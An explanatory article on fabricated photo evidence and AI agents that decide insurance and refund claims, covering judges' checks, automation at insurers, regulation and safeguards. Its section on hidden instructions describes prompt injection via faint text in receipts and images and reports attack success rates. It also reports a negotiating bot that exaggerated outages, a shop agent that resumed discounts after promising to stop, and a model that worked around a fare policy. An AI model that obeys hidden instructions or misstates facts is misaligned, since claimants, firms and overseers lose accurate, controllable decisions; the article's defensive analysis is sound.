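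The shortage of decisions is a poor guide to how many doctored pictures judges see. Small-claims judges often give their reasons aloud and publish nothing. A judge who distrusts a photograph can rule that the claimant hasn't proved the loss, which leaves no record of a suspected fake. A picture that fooled the judge will appear in the ruling as genuine. Most small disputes end at the insurer or the refund desk and never reach a judge.

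### What a judge can do cheaply

Examining the image closely is of little use. People do no better than chance at identifying images from the best generators, and the Canadian guidance warns judges against relying on their own eyes because the flaws that expose a fake today may disappear. Under the guidance, detectors are only an aid, and a party who relies on one is expected to have an expert explain its method and error rates. This requirement rules detectors out as proof in most small claims. Judges can do more by asking about things other than the image.

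| Request | What it can reveal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask who took the picture, where they stood and what happened next | A story that changes, or a picture that nobody can vouch for | A well-prepared liar, or an honest person who is nervous |
| Ask to see it on the phone that took it | The date, and the pictures taken just before and after it | The owner has replaced the phone, or saved a fake to its gallery |
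| Ask for the object, or the part that the garage removed | Whether the damage exists at all | The owner has repaired it, eaten it or thrown it away |
| Ask for a record from someone outside the dispute | Whether the event fits what a garage, courier or utility company recorded | The record doesn't exist, or getting it means a second hearing |

The first request takes a few minutes. According to Lee, the Canadian guidance is that judges should notice who is vouching for a piece of evidence and listen for careful phrases such as "I received this video from another person". Someone who says this may be honest but can't confirm what the video shows. In both Mendones and Dawu, the answers to a judge's questions made the evidence look less credible than the images alone had.

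A judge should be more cautious about drawing conclusions from how a witness speaks than from what the witness says. A driver speaking in her second language may hesitate over everything, but if she says that the bollard was on the left and the dent is on the right, the judge can check both claims.

Photographs are worth checking on the party's phone, since most people bring it to the hearing. A photograph of the bumper is more convincing in a camera roll, between pictures of the shopping and the car park sign, than in a PDF. Anyone can stage a sequence like this, but it takes more planning than most people will do for £650. In an online tribunal, the adjudicator can ask the party to hold the object up to the camera during a video call.

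The second and third requests work only if people know about them in time. Courts already write to both sides before a hearing to tell them which documents to send. The same letter could ask them to keep the original files and to bring the phone and, if it is portable, the damaged object. This would cost almost nothing and would let a judge ask why someone came without them. Many people will have a good reason, such as a driver whose garage scrapped the bumper before anyone doubted her.

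If the doubt remains, the judge doesn't have to decide whether anyone fabricated evidence. The driver has the burden of proof, but she can win on the garage's invoice without the photograph. If the photograph is all she has and the judge can't decide, she loses without a finding of fraud. A renter whose card the hire firm has already charged is worse off because he has to pay the court fee and start the case, even if the firm still has to prove that he caused the scratch.

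## When an AI agent decides the claim

Few disputes go before a judge, and software now processes many claims without a claims handler. At the American insurer Lemonade, it processed roughly 55% of claims from start to finish at the end of 2025, according to the company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K*.

### What the agents decide and what people still sign

A Lemonade customer reports a loss by chatting with a bot called AI Jim, which takes 96% of first reports without human help and can pay a claim in as little as two seconds. The bot passes a claim to a human expert if it isn't authorised to settle it or if the claim raises a concern. In 2021, during a public row over its analysis of claimants' videos, Lemonade said it never let AI reject a claim.

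Allianz's German pet insurance works similarly. The customer uploads a vet's invoice, software extracts the text, and AI models check details such as the date and policy number against the policy. Uncertain cases go to a person. In 2025 the system handled 49.7% of claims without human involvement, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

Allianz's Project Nemo, which began in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. The company's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents. One plans the work, one monitors data security, and four others check the customer's cover, look up the weather, look for signs of fraud and work out the payment. An audit agent summarises the results for an employee, who makes the payment decision. All this takes less than five minutes. Allianz says payout decisions "are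 never automated", but elsewhere it says only that potential rejections go to experienced handlers, so it is unclear whether a person still approves every payment.

Nemo's weather check uses a record the claimant can't alter, which makes it more useful against fabricated evidence than a closer look at a photograph of rotten food. But the check can't show whether a particular fridge lost power or what was in it.

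These insurers are more willing to let software approve a claim than refuse one. This protects honest claimants from automatic refusal, but it also means that a fabricated picture that raises no concern gets the least human attention.

Refund desks are less open about who decides. In the Chinese interview study, merchants described software that approved refunds after certain keywords appeared in a chat. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, including questions about refunds, returns and disputes. An assistant that answers questions about refunds has less power than one that grants them, though customers may not notice the difference.

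Arbitration, in which two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, keeps a person in charge. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI summarises their claims and exhibits, and each side can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts a decision, called an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft, as the association's *AI Arbitrator* explains.

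The association planned to extend the tool to other types of case later in 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). A procedure based only on documents would be a poor way to judge a doubtful photograph because it doesn't allow live questioning. In the Dawu tenancy case, the landlord's daughter gave way when the judge questioned her about the meters.

### The operators' case

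Allianz says Nemo cut the average time for a food claim under A$500 from about seven days to less than one. Speed matters to claimants, and PYMNTS's *Lemonade and Porch Show AI Is Rewriting Insurance Math* reports that 38% of car insurance customers are in the least satisfied group when payments are slow.

Agents are also cheap. Lemonade says the first reports AI Jim takes add nothing to its claims overhead. Low costs could make it worthwhile to check claims that firms now pay without checking. The £2 check described earlier saves only 15p per claim on £15 meals. An equally accurate check that cost 5p, and did perhaps £5 of harm to each honest customer it wrongly delayed, would cost about 10p per claim in total, less than the 15p it saved.

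Consistency is another attraction, since two handlers may treat the same dent differently. An agent is also available at night and in many languages, more than 35 in the case of Klarna's assistant at launch. Someone who dreads a phone call in a second language may find it easier to type. However, the operators' published figures measure speed and cost, and don't show how many more people claim. The American Arbitration Association reports early savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time from its tool. These may be estimates, because the tool hadn't issued an award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel.

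### Why a firm might accept the losses

The four multimodal models that Tan and colleagues tested on SLED-1400 detected an average of 44.1% of the generated images. If such a model decides which claims go to a person, it will automatically pay claims that rely on the other 55.9% unless something besides the picture reveals the fraud.

An insurer could still save money by using an agent. Suppose it automates 10,000 claims of $250 each and saves $30 in handling costs per claim, or $300,000 in total. If 2% of the claims rest on generated images, the agent wrongly pays 112 of those 200, which costs $28,000. Even if human handlers would have caught every fake, the agent would remain cheaper until about one claim in five was fabricated.

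The calculation assumes that the share of false claims stays the same, but automatic payment is likely to attract more of them. Lemonade tells investors that its algorithms might not work as intended and could overpay claims.

### Many firms, one blind spot

All four models in Tan and colleagues' test missed the same 38.8% of generated images, so firms that build their agents on similar models are likely to miss the same fakes.

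Suppose ten insurers each have a check that catches half of all fakes, and a fraudster sends all ten the same fabricated claim. If the checks fail independently, about five insurers will catch it, and the chance that all ten miss it is roughly one in a thousand. If all ten use the same model, they all miss it half the time. The average number of catches is five in both cases, but shared alerts help only if at least one insurer catches the fake.

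Insurers that sell cover for other companies' AI worry that one shared model could cause many losses at once, which PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) describes as accumulation risk. An insurer can reduce this risk in its own claims department by combining a model with a different kind of check, such as a weather record or a call to the garage.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

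A language model receives the firm's instructions and the claimant's documents as one stream of input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words are commands and which are evidence. A claimant can exploit this by putting text in a receipt or photograph that tells the agent to approve the claim, a technique called prompt injection. The text may be too small or faint for a person to notice. In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated images whose hidden text became legible only after an AI system shrank them.

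AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, measured how often AI agents follow hostile instructions hidden in the data they read. The agents carried out 97 tasks in simulated settings, including a bank, an office and a travel service. These attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect them cut this to 8%.

The 8% is probably too optimistic against someone who keeps trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The defences' designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Newer models resist better, but a claims agent still has to read material submitted by strangers.

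People will hide instructions to an AI in a document even for modest rewards. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden text asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. Unlike an odd shadow or missing metadata, such text has almost no innocent explanation. An investigator still needs to find out who wrote it, since the claimant may have received the document from a garage or a contractor.

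### How agents do on refund tests

The best-known test of customer-service agents is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells such agents, published in 2024. One language model plays a customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The customer might want to return two items from an order, for example. The agent must talk to the customer, follow the firm's written policy and update a database of orders, and it passes if the database ends up in the correct state. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

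GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, passed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline ones. When the researchers ran each task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. The same request could therefore get a refund on one attempt and a refusal on the next, which weakens the argument that AI agents decide claims consistently.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 86% of the retail tasks and 70% of the airline tasks on an updated version of the test, and later models are stronger. Some apparent failures are debatable. One task expected the agent to refuse to change a cheap airline ticket because the policy forbade changes to that class. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket to a class that allowed changes and then changed it. The airline's rules permitted both steps, and Anthropic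 presented this as good problem-solving. A firm that let an agent decide refunds might object if the agent found a way within the rules to grant one the firm had meant to rule out.

The test is a weak guide to photo claims because it uses facts the agent can look up in a database. The agent can check whether a customer bought insurance, but no database records the condition of a lamp after it left the warehouse. A high score shows that an agent can follow a refund policy. A firm would need a separate test, with real and fabricated pictures, to find out how well the agent judges evidence.

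### Claimants who learn what gets approved

A claimant can easily try an agent many times. If a particular kind of fake gets through one time in five, someone who sends five different versions has a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. A human handler would probably notice a fifth picture of the same lamp, but an agent that treats every conversation as new won't, unless the firm's system links the attempts by account, device or image.

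Persistent customers can win concessions from AI agents without fabricating evidence. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff talked Claude into issuing discount codes and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. Claude said it would stop the discounts but resumed them within days. The customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary shoppers would try this.

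A method that fools a chatbot can also spread. The people who posted their doctored burger photographs online showed it to others, and it works for every reader until the firm changes the chatbot. Firms can shorten that period by watching for sudden rises in one kind of complaint, as Zomato did with reports of smashed cakes.

### Staff who approve what the agent proposes

A human signature protects a claimant only if the person signing examines the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna objected to the account and described the software as simple sorting technology.

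Professional decision-makers make the same mistake even without a quota. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in a CA$1.2m dispute between a clinic and a health authority because every legal source it cited was fictitious. The arbitrator said he had written the decision himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Checking whether a bumper is really dented takes much longer than the few minutes needed to look up a citation, so a busy employee has even more reason to trust the agent.

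The design of the review affects how carefully people check a claim. Nemo's reviewer reads a summary that another agent wrote. If the fraud agent missed something in the picture, the summary will probably omit it too, and the reviewer would have to open the original file to find it. An insurer can test its reviewers by adding claims it knows to be false and counting how many they stop. If they stop none, their sign-off does little except delay claims.

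### Wrongful refusals at scale

A fault in an AI agent can affect everyone it deals with, whereas a careless human handler can wrong a few dozen people before a manager notices. The clearest example is MiDAS, a computer system older than today's agents. The US state of Michigan used it from October 2013 to August 2015 to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims, and it could accuse people without any employee reviewing the case. The state later reviewed 22,427 of those accusations and found that 93% were wrong.

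Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount, and the state seized some people's wages and tax refunds. Many people had to prove that an ordinary discrepancy, such as two records that divided the same earnings differently, was not a lie. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not analyze photographs. Its errors continued for almost two years, partly because each person saw only their own case.

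A similar fault in a claims agent could be harder to spot. If the agent distrusted creased thermal receipts, as many people did in Tan and colleagues' study, it might reject £20 claims from thousands of honest people. Few would complain, and the insurer would record the refusals as savings.

### Agents on both sides

Claimants can use agents too. An agent that can buy a policy needs few new skills to file a claim on it. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reported that insurers were opening their sales channels, with conditions, to customers' AI agents, which collect quotes and compare premiums. Two months earlier, the technology chief of the insurer Guardian Life had warned that agents were already calling insurers, according to Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026).

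An agent could choose the photographs, write the description and send the claim for the driver with the dented bumper. If the insurer's agent refused the claim, the driver's agent could ask why, supply the garage's invoice and draft a complaint to the ombudsman. This would help honest people who now give up. The renter who faced a $195 Hertz bill would have gained only $32.50 on average by contesting it, which was hardly worth an evening of his time. If an agent did the work, he would have no reason to accept the discount.

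Firms would gain in the same way. A firm loses money contesting a £15 chargeback if this takes £10 of staff time and recovers £6 on average, but it would make money if an agent could do the work for 50p. Each side would then contest nearly everything, and much of the extra work would fall on ombudsmen and courts, which still rely on people.

A claimant's agent may also invent things. In December 2022 DoNotPay demonstrated a bot that negotiated with Comcast, an American internet provider, through its customer-service chat and saved a DoNotPay engineer $120 a year. DoNotPay's founder said the bot had exaggerated the internet outages, as a customer would. An agent told to get the largest payout could similarly fabricate a photograph, perhaps without its user knowing. The insurer would then receive it from someone who honestly believed her claim was accurate. Under English law, her position would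 depend on whether she had cared if the claim was true, as it does when a chatbot writes the claim.

Magentic Marketplace (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where AI agents bought from other AI agents. Hidden instructions led some models to send every payment to a cheating seller, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them. The models also tended to accept the first offer they received. If claimants' agents behave the same way, a firm could save money by opening with a low offer, and people with weaker agents would lose the most.

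### What the law requires

The most general rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

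Refusing to pay £650 under an insurance policy probably counts as a legal effect, since the customer has a contractual right to money due under the policy. A refused refund for a £15 meal is harder to classify. A firm may still be covered by the rule if it adds a person who simply signs off every decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a fraud score that a claims handler always follows.

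The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). An early compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In May the Council was still negotiating the package. Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions as long as firms tell people about them and let people contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

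The EU AI Act places stricter duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. The only high-risk use specific to insurance is assessing risk and setting prices for life and health cover, according to Mondaq's *EIOPA consults on draft opinion on AI governance and risk management*. An agent that settles claims for cars or spoiled food is therefore not high-risk. An AI system that helps an arbitrator apply the law to the facts is, so a tool that drafts an award over a cracked worktop faces stricter duties than one that refuses an insurance claim for the same worktop. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

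The European actuaries' association, AAE (2025), pointed out that automated claims handling can carry significant risks even though it is not on the list. Existing insurance law still applies to these systems. In August 2025, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2025), issued an opinion that covers record-keeping, explainability and human oversight but creates no new requirements.

American insurance regulators took a similar approach in a model bulletin that their national association adopted in December 2023. It tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI, including systems they buy from others, and states that laws on unfair claims practices apply whatever tool makes the decision. It doesn't require a person to review each refusal. About half the states had adopted the bulletin by the end of 2025.

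Some states require a human to make the decision, but only in health insurance. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, and bars AI from refusing treatment on that ground. Texas and Arizona have passed similar laws. A 2025 Florida bill would have required all insurers to have a qualified person make any decision to refuse a claim, but it didn't pass that year. Most American drivers have no right to a human decision on a claim for a dented bumper.

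Arbitration is stricter about who may decide a case. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, and the Quebec court held that AI may assist an arbitrator but not drive the decision. In the United States, an expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* questioned whether courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

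A firm is also responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow that, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this a "remarkable submission", found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about CA$812, including interest and fees.

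The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few firms would want to repeat the argument. A screenshot of the conversation helped Moffatt win, but anyone could now fabricate one. A customer who relies on a chatbot's promise should ask the firm for its own log of the chat, and a firm that deletes its logs will struggle to show that a screenshot is false.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it doesn't stop |
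|---|---|---|
| A cap on each automatic payment | The loss from one mistake | Many claims just below the cap |
| Separating the agent that reads evidence from the one that pays | Hidden instructions | A convincing fake without any |
| Random audit by people | Errors that nobody reports | Anything that happens before the audit |
| Appeal to a person | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments, and refusals that nobody appeals |

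Caps are the simplest safeguard to add. About 95% of Allianz's Australian food claims ask for no more than A$500, so a cap at that level hardly slows the system. But 400 false claims at the cap would cost A$200,000. A firm can also limit the total its agents pay in a day, though after a storm that limit would delay honest customers when they most need quick payment. The firm could raise the limit only for areas where the electricity company confirms that the power failed.

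A firm could separate reading the evidence from paying the claim by having one model look at the photograph and fill in a form with fixed choices, such as the object, the type of damage and a price band. A second system, which never sees the picture or any text from the claimant, would apply the policy and pay. Hidden instructions could then distort the form but couldn't trigger a payment directly. Google researchers tested a stricter version, called CaMeL, on AgentDojo's tasks in 2025. It completed 77% of them with guarantees against this kind of attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Nemo also divides its work among agents, but this protects against hidden instructions only if the claimant's text never reaches the agent that sets the payment.

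Random audits are the only one of these safeguards that measures both how often an agent pays false claims and how often it refuses valid ones. An auditor might pick 200 automatically paid pet claims and phone the vets. If every invoice is genuine, the firm can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5% of such claims are false. Auditors should also sample refusals, because wrongly refused customers often give up. Allianz compares its agents' results with the eventual outcomes of claims. This can reveal a sudden change, but it can't identify undetected fakes, because they end up as paid claims like genuine ones.

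An appeals process only helps customers who are willing to use it. In 2023, Americans with health plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, according to the health research organisation KFF, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that people appealed. Appeals work better if the refusal notice links directly to a person who can overturn the decision.
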